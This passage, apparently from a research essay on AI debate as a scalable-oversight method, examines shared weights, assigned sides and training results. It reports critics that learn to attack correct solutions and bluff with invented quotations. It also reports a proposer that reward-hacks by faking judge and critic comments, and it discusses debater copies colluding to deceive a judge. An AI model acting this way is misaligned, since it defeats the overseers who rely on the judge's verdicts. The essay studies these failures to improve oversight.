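P is what the honest side gains if its character uses more of the network's ability than the liar's character does, and it is negative if the liar's character uses more. Sharing weights makes G zero because both characters draw on the same network, but it doesn't determine P.

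P can also change during training, even though the two debaters have identical weights throughout. Suppose the truth gives the honest side a 50-point rating advantage and the model's reluctance to deceive initially adds another 150. If nothing else differs, the honest side is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. Training rewards the liar whenever it wins, so the reluctance may wear off, which would leave the honest side 50 points ahead and winning 57% of the time. If the liar then develops a bolder and more charming manner that gains it 120 points with this judge, the honest side falls 70 points behind and wins 40% of the time.

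The figures are invented, but they show why a good result early in training could be misleading. Most of the apparent advantage of arguing for the truth came from the model's reluctance to lie.

A little calculus shows how an update for one debater reaches the other. Suppose training makes an honest speech y_h more likely under the honest side's prompt, h. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of a dishonest speech y_d under the liar's prompt, d, is roughly

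Δ log π(y_d | d) ≈ η · A · (g_h · g_d)

Here η is the size of the step and A is how much better the honest speech did than usual. The gradients g_h and g_d are the directions in which moving the weights makes the honest and dishonest speeches more likely. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and rewarding the honest speech also makes the dishonest one more likely. Rewarding the honest speech makes the dishonest one less likely if the gradients point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles.

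In Go, a habit that helps Black usually helps White, because they face nearly the same problem. In debate, the product probably varies by habit. Both debaters benefit from finding the decisive quotation in a long story, so practice on either side should help the other. But admitting uncertainty may help the honest side and hurt the liar, in which case each side's training partly undoes the other's. SPIRAL keeps a separate reward average for each role, which makes A a fairer measure of each speech, but the update still affects the other role because both roles share the same weights.

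This transfer could favour honesty. If the honest side wins more often, its updates may make the whole network more honest, and the liar may get worse at lying. Two networks with separate weights would not influence each other in this way.

### "No one is forced to lie"

Supporters of debate have a reply that could make most of these worries irrelevant to free-choice debate, the design that Irving and colleagues proposed. Irving and colleagues give this reply in a section titled "No one is forced to lie". They didn't want to reward an adversary for fooling the judge, partly because nobody can say in advance what would count as fooling the judge and partly to avoid training agents to deceive.

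If honest play is an equilibrium, both debaters can have the same instructions, defend the same answer and play the same character, so there need not be a second character whose strength might differ. P is then zero, and the debate resembles Go again, with the same player on both sides.

The persona research gives this reply some support. If the effects of training on bad behaviour can spread to unrelated situations, the effects of training on honest answers might too. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training data made the resulting assistant behave better. An honest debater that keeps winning might become a more honest assistant in general, a benefit that a Go program couldn't offer.

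But honesty is an equilibrium only if no dishonest strategy beats it more than half the time, and those strategies include every character the network could learn to play. A smooth talker who uses all of the network's ability might beat an honest debater who uses less of it. If so, honesty isn't an equilibrium, even though both debaters have the same weights and neither has to lie.

When debaters choose freely, honest and dishonest characters meet less often, especially once both debaters have settled on the same answer. But debaters will still try false answers as they explore, and the honest character has to win those debates.

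The reply also fits some forms of debate better than others. When a critic attacks a proposer's solution, the critic earns more reward if the judge rejects it. An honest critic can therefore expect to lose when the solution is correct, which gives the critic a reason to mislead the judge even if nobody tells it to lie.

### What assigned sides can test

The digit game and the studies by Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all assign the debaters' sides, as do most debate experiments. Assigning sides introduces the opposing character that the reply about free choice is meant to avoid.

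Assigning sides to the debaters is useful because it tests whether the honest side can beat a liar. Irving and colleagues explain that if the honest side can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. Honest debaters would then be in equilibrium. If both debaters were free to tell the truth, the experiment might never test this condition.

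However, the test depends on how well the dishonest side lies. Irving and colleagues thought assigned sides would be particularly useful with human debaters, since people may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that machines would not be. Today's language models have been extensively trained to be honest, so in this respect they are more like people than like the machines the 2018 paper had in mind. The condition refers to the strongest liar the network could become, but telling such a model to lie may produce a much weaker one. The honest side's win rate would then be too high.

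Training the liar makes it less reluctant to lie and gives the honest side a stronger opponent. But it also rewards successful deception, which the original design was meant to avoid, and the liar shares its weights with the model that will later answer questions. Inoculation prompting gives some reason to hope that a model told to play the liar won't become more deceptive outside that role.

For the same reason, results from debates with assigned sides may not predict what happens when models choose their own. Assigned sides might give poor results because the model was an unusually good liar that free-choice training would never have produced, or good results because it was a reluctant liar. Free choice doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the models that Carro and colleagues tested often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to prefer.

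## What happens when both sides are trained

Prompting a model to argue a side shows how well it argues before training, but not what it learns once winning brings a reward.

Experiments measure success in two ways. Judge accuracy is how often the judge reaches the right verdict after a debate. Answer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answer is right. The two can move in opposite directions, and answer accuracy is the more direct test because a finished system usually answers without a debate.

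### Two early experiments on reading questions

The early training experiments measured only judge accuracy, because they told each debater which answer to defend. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude 2 on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One model wrote an argument for each of two answers without seeing the opposing argument. The judge read both arguments but not the passage. Training rewarded the winning argument and penalized the losing one by the same amount, which depended on how strongly the judge preferred the winner. The judge was trained at the same time, using the correct answers.

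On 500 new questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures compare earlier and later versions of the judge, so they measure the benefit of training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to better verdicts, but a gap in Elo rating between the two debaters seriously affected judge accuracy. This supports the concern about unequal debaters.

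Arnesen and colleagues later kept the judge fixed and trained only the debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After training, it won 82.5% of debates against its starting version. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo already trained on human verdicts, answered 433 test questions. It was right 4 percentage points more often when the trained model debated itself than when the starting version did. The researchers also trained consultants, models that argue without an opponent. They became more persuasive, but they didn't make the judge more accurate.

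Having an opponent seems to have changed what the model learned. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' methods also worked better on another judge, GPT-4o. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

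Replying to the opponent mattered much less. When the judge read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. The judge was also as accurate when each debater had one turn, with no chance to reply, as when each had two. The judge seems to have gained mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers, and little from the debaters' attempts to refute each other.

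### Better solutions and a misleading critic

Measuring answer accuracy requires a model that chooses its own answer. Wells, Velja and colleagues used such a model in July 2026, in a run that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the short version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The long version let the proposer reply before the critic spoke again.

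The solutions became more accurate in both versions. Debate did better than training the proposer to convince the judge with no critic present, but worse than training it with an answer key. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. When they used Qwen itself as the judge, all the methods performed about equally well.

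Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it weaker. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to reason within that limit.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution, right or wrong. It called correct solutions incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In the long version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge may also have found the attack more convincing because the critic had seemed fair until then.

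Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because of the way training compares rewards. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and training compared each solution's reward with the average for those eight solutions. The critiques had their own average, as in SPIRAL. Suppose the judge accepts correct solutions with probability *a* and incorrect ones with probability *b*, and a share *q* of the solutions are correct. The average reward for a solution is then qa + (1 − q)b, and a correct solution beats this average by

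a − [qa + (1 − q)b] = (1 − q)(a − b)

An incorrect solution falls below the average by q(a − b). Only the difference between *a* and *b* affects what the proposer learns.

For example, suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time. The critic then becomes harsher, and the judge accepts only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Its verdicts are now right only half the time, but *a* − *b* is still 0.3, so the proposer has the same incentive to produce correct solutions.

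This wouldn't work if solutions and critiques shared one average. The two rewards in a debate add up to one, so the common average would be 0.5. A correct solution would earn only 0.4 against the harsher critic, so training would discourage it.

Separate averages can't help if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything. Then *a* and *b* are both zero, and the proposer learns nothing about which solutions are correct.

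### Why free-choice debaters give the same answer

The critic is harsh partly because the rules reward attacks on correct solutions. Free-choice debate between two proposals avoids this, but when Wells, Velja and colleagues tried it, the debaters often offered essentially the same solution. They then agreed with each other or argued about details that didn't affect whether the solution was right.

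Two copies of one model are likely to give the same answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 80% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 20%. Two copies agree in 68% of debates (0.8² + 0.2²). In those debates, neither copy can win by having the better answer, so training rewards something else, such as clearer writing or a more confident tone. In 4% of debates, both copies give the wrong answer, and neither gains by exposing a mistake it has also made.

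Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they abandoned debates between two proposers early on. They explain that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each one only on its final answer.

Assigning sides doesn't fully solve this problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the risk that debaters trained to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and just word it differently, so each debater was told to stay consistent with a broader true or false view of the topic.

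Shared weights therefore make it harder to get useful disagreement from free-choice debate. Using a proposer and a critic guarantees disagreement, but it again rewards the critic for attacking correct answers.

### A longer run with limits on the critic

Kenton and colleagues restrained their critic with word limits. Their model's accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with a judge but no critic. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between using a judge alone and using an answer key.

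The two-point difference is less certain than it may look. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer learned reward hacking, exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. One trick was to write fake comments from the judge or the critic, which it did about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a trained critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

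The trained critic still wasn't honest. Its usual prompt told it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did. By late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to look for the strongest case against the solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. Prompts had little lasting effect on the proposer either. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. In this run, the reward influenced behavior more than the prompt did, although telling a model to misbehave is a much milder test than training against one that has learned to misbehave.

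Cross-play between checkpoints suggests that the critic stopped improving about 25% of the way through training and the proposer at about 40%. To find out why the critic stalled, the researchers trained it separately using correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Persuading the judge was harder for the critic than recognising the truth, and making the two debaters more equal wouldn't solve that problem.

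### Optimizing the two sides separately

Comparing debate with a judge alone can't show whether the critic needs training, because the benefit might come from having any critic at all. To separate these possibilities, researchers can optimize the proposer while using a static critic, which they prompt but don't train.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared static and optimized critics by selecting from a large set of outputs instead of changing a model's weights. This is called best-of-N selection. It works as follows:

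1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question.
2. It then writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each solution with one critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
4. The critic draws *m* critiques of a solution at random and uses the one that lowers the judge's score most. The solution's value is the average score it would get in this way.
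5. The proposer draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest value.
6. The researchers check how often the submitted solution is correct.

The selection is nested because the proposer chooses the solution that best survives the critic's choice. Larger *n* and *m* mean stronger optimization, and a static critic has *m* = 1.

The researchers don't need to repeat the random draws many times, because they can calculate the probabilities. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the proposer submits the solution with rank *r* with probability

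(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below *r*. With 50 solutions, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10.

The study used 28 questions from three domains: programming problems, visual grid puzzles, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The full version also included 20 replies to each critique, which required about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question.

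Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a static critic prevented that decline. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

Optimizing the critic as well made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. The researchers found the same pattern with other debaters and judges, and with 30 randomly selected questions. They also let some proposers think at greater length, to match the length of the debates. Compared with this extra thinking, debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles but worse on proofs.

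The average combines results that varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, the optimized critic improved accuracy, apparently because it was better at finding an input where the solution failed. On another problem, no critique contained a working counterexample, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

One of the successes is less reassuring than it appears. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer's formula, NM(NM + N − 1), gives 6 for two arms of length one. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. A stronger critique gave 4, and the score fell to zero.

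Both critiques were wrong. It takes one step to reach the first arm and one to return to the centre. From there, half of all steps lead to the unvisited arm, and the other half lead back to the old one and require another step to return. The average number of further steps, *E*, therefore satisfies E = 1 + ½(1 + E), which gives 3, so the correct total is 5. The stronger critique used an input where the formula does fail, but it persuaded the judge with false arithmetic. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge doesn't ensure that their reasoning is sound.

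### The case for leaving the critic untrained

These results suggest a simpler method than training two equal debaters. Developers could train only the proposer and have an unchanged copy of the model criticize each solution. The critic gets no reward for winning, so it can't learn to denounce every solution or praise one before attacking it. Developers could also test its reliability just once, since it doesn't change during training.

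A follow-up analysis in the comments under the study by Arcadia Alignment strengthens this case. It separates two benefits of writing many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, because it gives a better estimate of how good a solution is. Choosing the most damaging critique added very little, except on the programming problems when the proposer could reply. Developers might therefore do better to collect more critiques from an ordinary critic than to train a stronger one.

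In untrained debates, Elasky and colleagues found that an opening critique helped the judge about as much as a debate with further replies. If this holds in training, the critic only has to find errors that the judge would miss, and doesn't have to match the proposer's skill in a long argument.

The main objection is that a static critic and a fixed judge together form a fixed grader. A proposer that can learn to fool the judge may also learn to fool the pair, for example by making only the kinds of mistakes that the critic overlooks. A static critic would keep overlooking those mistakes, whereas training would reward it for finding them.

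Arcadia Alignment accepts that its experiment may have stopped too early to see this. Best-of-N selection can choose only from solutions the model already writes. A trick that appears in one solution out of 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. Reinforcement learning could reward that trick when it appears and make it more common on all other questions. In DeepMind's run without a critic, imitating the judge or critic spread this way until the proposer did it almost every time.

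Small effects were also hard to detect. Stronger selection puts more weight on a few critiques, so the results become noisier when a trained critic should make the biggest difference. On the programming problems with replies, the optimized critic seemed to help slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The questions may have been too easy. In two of the three domains, accuracy was already near its maximum with a static critic and a reply, which left little room for improvement.

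The debaters had no private reasoning either, which may have made the critics weaker than they would be in practice. A critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

Kenton and colleagues, however, report that frozen critics did no better than no critic in reinforcement learning experiments, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. These experiments were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them. The researchers also accessed the frozen critics through an API, so those critics may have differed from the trained critic in other ways.

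Both findings could be right, because a frozen critic may be enough at first and then fail once the proposer has learned its weaknesses. A good test would be to train the same proposer against a frozen copy of itself and, separately, against a copy that is also trained, continuing until the proposer starts to fool the frozen one. If accuracy then fell only with the frozen critic, the case for training both sides would be much stronger.

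### When neither side learns

Training both sides is useful only if they can learn the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, for both roles in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same model and were then trained separately.

In the main experiment, the estimator trained at every step and the prover at every fifth step, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues advised. Although more capable language models supplied the correct verdicts on the subclaims, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim it was defending, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every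 level.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a result of using small models, because a game can have the right incentives at equilibrium and still give models too little useful feedback to reach it. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from simpler ones, such as small models, short debates and unreliable verdicts, which they also list as likely causes. Training the largest model for 120 steps took four days.

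The experiment shows that equal starting weights are of little use when both copies are too weak to break down a claim or judge its parts. Because the prover barely changed, the results don't tell us how a well-trained prover would behave.

### How capable the judge has to be

A good critic can't help a judge who doesn't know how to use the criticism. Elasky and colleagues studied this using untrained models on programming, logic and mathematics problems. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution. The critic was free to agree with the proposer.

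Debate improved the judge's verdicts in five of eight combinations of subject and models. The measure was macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. When Qwen3.5-35B judged a larger Qwen model's programs, it scored 0.69 with consultancy and 0.83 with debate. The much smaller Qwen3-4B, judging Qwen3.5-35B, scored 0.74 with either method.

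Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a minimum level of capability. Judges below that level tended to summarize the critic's argument without checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try.

The floor depends on more than the judge's ability to solve the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the earlier paper on this research, reports that Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, yet its score as a judge rose from 0.77 to 0.91 with debate. gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems but gained almost nothing. Its critic was hardly better than it was at recognising correct programs, so the critic had little to add even if the judge used its arguments well.

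The choice of comparison also affects how many results count as successes. In mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 as a judge with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, so debate counts as an improvement over consultancy. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it read only the solution. The proposer's one-sided defence had lowered the judge's score, and debate avoided that harm without improving on the solution alone.

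Judges above the floor may still trust the critic too much. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap probably arises because critics tend to make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often just approving the critic's verdict. That works well when the critic is trying to be accurate, but a critic trained to win could exploit it, as the one facing Llama 3.1 8B did.

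In the discussion of these results, Julian Michael raised the related objection that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and doesn't test adversarial debate, since the critic could agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds of debate in training. A judge might need to be considerably more capable when the critic has a reason to mislead it.

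A more capable judge also does not always gain more from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of people without expertise from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that decline could be due to chance. The people had much more room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

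Debate rules can also make up for some of a judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Even so, training with this critic gave better results than training with the weakened judge alone. When the proposer could reply to the critic, its accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

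## What is lost and gained when the debaters are separate models

The critic that learned to present invented quotations to a weakened judge shared its weights with the model that wrote the solutions, so developers could not keep the solver without also keeping the critic's learned bluffing. They could avoid this by training a separate network for each side, but they would then need another way to keep the two equally capable.

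### Keeping the liar's rewards away from the honest debater

In a debate with assigned sides, a single network earns rewards both for true arguments and for successful lies. With two networks, one (H) can always defend the true answer and the other (D) the false one. Rewards for deception then change only D's weights, and after training the developers can keep H and delete D.

Using separate models removes direct transfer between the roles but leaves the incentives unchanged. In the longer debates that Kenton and colleagues ran with a weakened judge, the critic began using bold type and capital letters. The proposer did the same in its rebuttals and added accusations against the critic. The habit may have passed from one role to the other through shared weights. But both roles were trying to impress the same judge, so two separate networks might have learned it independently. H is also rewarded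 for winning, so if misleading arguments for the true answer win more often than sound ones, H will learn to mislead.

Sharing weights may also slow learning, since what one role learns can interfere with the other. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studied one model in opposed attacking and defending roles and found a tiny average conflict between the two roles' gradients. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.008, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The paper also found that separate trainable parameters prevent this conflict.

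A separate model may also notice mistakes that a copy would miss. Suppose a model consistently gets 20% of questions wrong. Its copy would make the same mistakes on the same questions. If it instead debated an equally accurate model whose mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 4% of questions. Real models learn from similar data, so their mistakes overlap more and the benefit would be smaller.

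Dividing the networks into H and D is difficult because somebody must know the true answer to give it to H. Without an answer key, developers can only separate the networks by role, with one proposing and the other criticising. The critic's rewards for attacking correct solutions then don't affect the proposer. But the proposer may be defending a false solution, and it earns a reward whenever that solution survives the criticism.

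### Could copies conspire against the judge?

Debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, an introduction from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of two models debating whether a lab should deploy them internally. If the models share a goal that deployment would serve, the one arguing against deployment could agree to lose. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also mention that their simple version of debate ignores the problem of collaboration between debaters.

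Suppose that losing on purpose lowers a debater's chance of winning by *a* and raises the chance of some outside result by *b*. If the debater values that result *V* times as much as winning, it gains by losing whenever

V · b > a

A debater that values only winning has V = 0 and never loses on purpose. Copies are worrying because they would probably share any outside goal, and each can predict the other's actions without communicating.

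Separate models are not clearly safer, though. In a 2020 Alignment Forum discussion about debates that stop being zero-sum, participants described ways for opponents to cooperate that mostly disappear when both are copies of one model. Two networks trained apart might learn different stand-ins for winning. Suppose the judge presses a button when Alice wins. Alice might learn to value a finger on the button, while Bob learns to value the absence of current in the wire beneath it. They could then achieve both goals by persuading someone to cut the wire and press the button.

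Even debaters with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if their beliefs differ. If I think something is chocolate and my enemy thinks it is poison, we both want me to eat it. Two copies of one model start with the same beliefs, which rules out most bargains of this kind.

The scoring rules can give debaters a common interest whether or not they share weights. Suppose a debater notices a flaw in its opponent's case. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by five percentage points, but it would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater should mention the flaw. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, the debater does better by keeping quiet. A penalty meant to encourage clear debates could therefore teach both sides to hide flaws in each other's cases.

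Experiments so far offer little evidence that copies conspire. Wells, Velja and colleagues found that copies often agreed, but two copies can reach the same answer without coordinating. In the DeepMind run, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, so the zero-sum reward made the copies less cooperative. Neither experiment gave the debaters a shared stake in anything outside the debate, so neither tested BlueDot's case.

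### What two networks give up

If the debaters come from different models, they may differ in capability before training starts. Developers can avoid this by starting both networks from the same checkpoint, but the weights diverge with the first update.

Separate networks also have less information about each other. The cross-examination argument for very long computations requires the honest debater to correctly predict how an earlier copy of the dishonest debater would answer any question. A separate network can query a saved copy of its opponent, but it can't query it about exponentially many details. It could train on its opponent's past answers to predict new ones, but its predictions would become outdated as the opponent changed.

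How much the honest debater needs to predict its opponent depends on the rules. In prover-estimator debate, the winning reply to a dishonest Alice can depend on her strategy in a complicated way. In the newer protocol by Li and colleagues, following the rules honestly is the best strategy against every opponent, so the honest debater doesn't need to predict the dishonest one.

Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would double the memory that training needs. The number of debates needn't double, because each debate already provides training data for both roles. But each network would learn only from its own role, so H would get no direct practice at finding flaws from the other side. However, developers could set each network's learning rate separately. Kenton and colleagues had to cut their learning rate to a quarter of the single-player rate to keep training stable.

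### How a small lead grows

Equal networks also become unequal by learning at different rates. Suppose that H and D start equally able and that the truth is worth 100 rating points. In each round of training, H gains 20 points of skill and D gains 24.

| Rounds of training | D's lead in skill | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 64% |
| 10 | 40 points | 59% |
| 25 | 100 points | 50% |
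| 50 | 200 points | 36% |
| 100 | 400 points | 15% |

After one round, the honest side's win rate has fallen by only about half a percentage point. By round 50, training favours lying as strongly as it favoured honesty at the start. This can happen without D having any special talent for lying. Lying may be easier to improve at, perhaps because D's earlier training had discouraged it and left more to learn.

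The gap might stop growing if D reached its limit first, but the reward doesn't ensure this, because it depends on who wins and has no term for keeping the networks equal.

Shared weights don't entirely prevent uneven improvement either. The DeepMind critic and proposer shared a network, which kept their general skill equal, but the critic stopped improving at its role well before the proposer did.

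Freezing one network would make the other's progress easier to follow, but the other would then be training against a fixed target. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that an adversary trained on its own settled into a few patterns, while one trained in self-play with shared weights stayed varied. This favours training both sides but is little evidence about whether they should share weights, because two separate networks trained together would also give each other a changing opponent.

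### What experiments with unequal debaters measured

Engels and colleagues study games between players of different ability and report success rates at a gap of 400 Elo points. In their debate game, that gap is between the debaters and the judge, not between one debater and the other.

The researchers call the player trying to defeat oversight the Houdini and the player trying to prevent this the Guard. In their debate game, the two debaters are Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. The debaters argue opposing sides over three rounds, and the judge then picks a winner. The researchers drew 20 questions from each of four datasets and calculated a success rate for each pairing of debater model and judge model, so one model appears to have supplied both debaters in each match.

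The judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues attribute the constant rating to the adversarial nature of debate. If both debaters come from the same model, a stronger liar also faces a stronger honest opponent, and the improvements can cancel out. The constant rating doesn't show what would happen if only the liar improved.

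Debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7% at a 400-point gap, compared with 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia and about 10% for two other games. But a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimate was also extrapolated from fitted lines, since the models tested were less than 280 points apart in general ability.

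*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise used one model for both debaters and varied the judge.

Cross-play matches unequal debaters, mostly to rank them. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) follows the usual practice of averaging each debater's win rate over both sides, then measuring judge accuracy separately in debates between identical copies.

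Neither number measures how often a strong liar beats a weaker honest debater. That rate is even harder to work out from Arnesen and colleagues' tournaments, where a model wins a question if the judge's confidence in it, averaged over one debate on each side, is above 50%. Suppose the judge has 70% confidence in model A when A defends the true answer and 35% when it defends the false one. A's average is 52.5%, so A wins the question despite losing the debate in which it lied. If every question went this way, A would have a perfect record even though the honest side won every debate.

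Anthropic found more direct evidence in 2023, when a rating gap between debaters seriously affected judge accuracy, though this result comes from one reading task and short arguments with no replies. There is also indirect evidence in a finding by Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. The critic may therefore keep up if both debaters are larger, but if only the proposer is larger, the critic faces harder answers without being any better at criticising them.

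### Two copies trained apart, or two adapters on one model

The simplest substitute for shared weights is to copy one checkpoint and train each copy to argue one side. The debaters start with equal knowledge and skill, but developers then have to measure how far they drift apart during training.

Arnesen and colleagues show that a small difference in training can affect how often a debater wins. They trained debaters with three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Debaters rewarded with the logarithm of the confidence, or with its log-odds, won 41% and 42% of the time against one rewarded with the confidence itself, a gap of roughly 60 rating points on their tournament's scale. These differences in reward were deliberate, and accidental ones might have smaller effects, but H and D would differ by more than a formula because they would be learning different jobs.

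Those different jobs also make the drift hard to measure. The normal way to compare two debaters is to swap their sides, but H has practised only telling the truth and D only lying, so H might do badly on the false side only because the task is unfamiliar. Developers could instead test each network against earlier versions of its opponent, as Kenton and colleagues did with checkpoints from slightly earlier and later in training. This shows whether each side is improving, but a 50-point gain by H is comparable to a 50-point gain by D only if the same judge and questions put both gains on the same scale.

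If the gap became too large, developers could copy one network's weights over the other's. That would make the two equally capable again, but it would either put the liar's training into the honest debater or erase what the liar had learned.

Separate adapters keep more of the model in common. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a fixed model behaves. In the common method called LoRA, a large weight matrix W stays frozen and training learns two thin matrices, A and B:

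W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Each side gets its own adapter, made up of A and B, so developers can delete the liar's adapter after training and don't have to store two full models. The honest side could also load the liar's adapter to predict its answers, which recovers some of the knowledge that separate networks lose.

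With adapters, the debaters share the same underlying model but can still use it differently. For example, one adapter might make its debater confident while the other makes its debater cautious. Developers therefore still need to measure how strong each debater is on its own side. They can't judge this by counting parameters or comparing the size of the weight changes, since a small change can have a large effect on how well a model argues. Small adapters may also limit how much either debater can learn, which could make the two look more equal than they would be after full training.

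### Matching debaters by rating

Developers could instead let the networks differ and pair those with equal Elo ratings. This equalizes their measured chances of winning, whatever their size or training. To estimate the ratings, developers would need to run many debates on questions with known answers, and repeat them as the networks change.

Small gaps take many debates to detect. To detect a gap at two standard errors, developers need about 200 debates if the gap is 50 points, about 1,200 if it is 20, and about 30,000 if it is four, as it is after the first round of the illustration above. Several debates on the same question provide less evidence than the same number on different questions, because their results tend to be correlated.

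A general measure of ability would be easier to obtain but less accurate. Engels and colleagues model skill at a particular game as constant up to some level of general ability, then rising with it, then constant again. Two models with the same general rating can therefore differ in debating skill, and a model can have a separate rating for each role.

Even a rating from debate itself can mislead if it averages over both sides. Suppose H is equally skilled on both sides, while D is 150 points worse than H at defending the truth and 150 points better at lying. Defending the truth again adds 100 points. When H is honest and D lies, H is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time. When they swap, D is 50 points behind and H wins 57%. H's average is 50%, so the debaters look evenly matched, even though D wins most debates when it lies and H is honest, which is the arrangement training would use.

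A rating can also be wrong because the debater wasn't trying. Khan and colleagues advised against optimizing debaters for judge accuracy partly because models assigned the false answer often concede. If the liar always conceded, the judge would always be right and the debate would be useless as a test. A reluctant liar would get a low rating, so developers might pair it with a weak honest opponent. Once training had removed the reluctance, the liar could be much stronger than that opponent.

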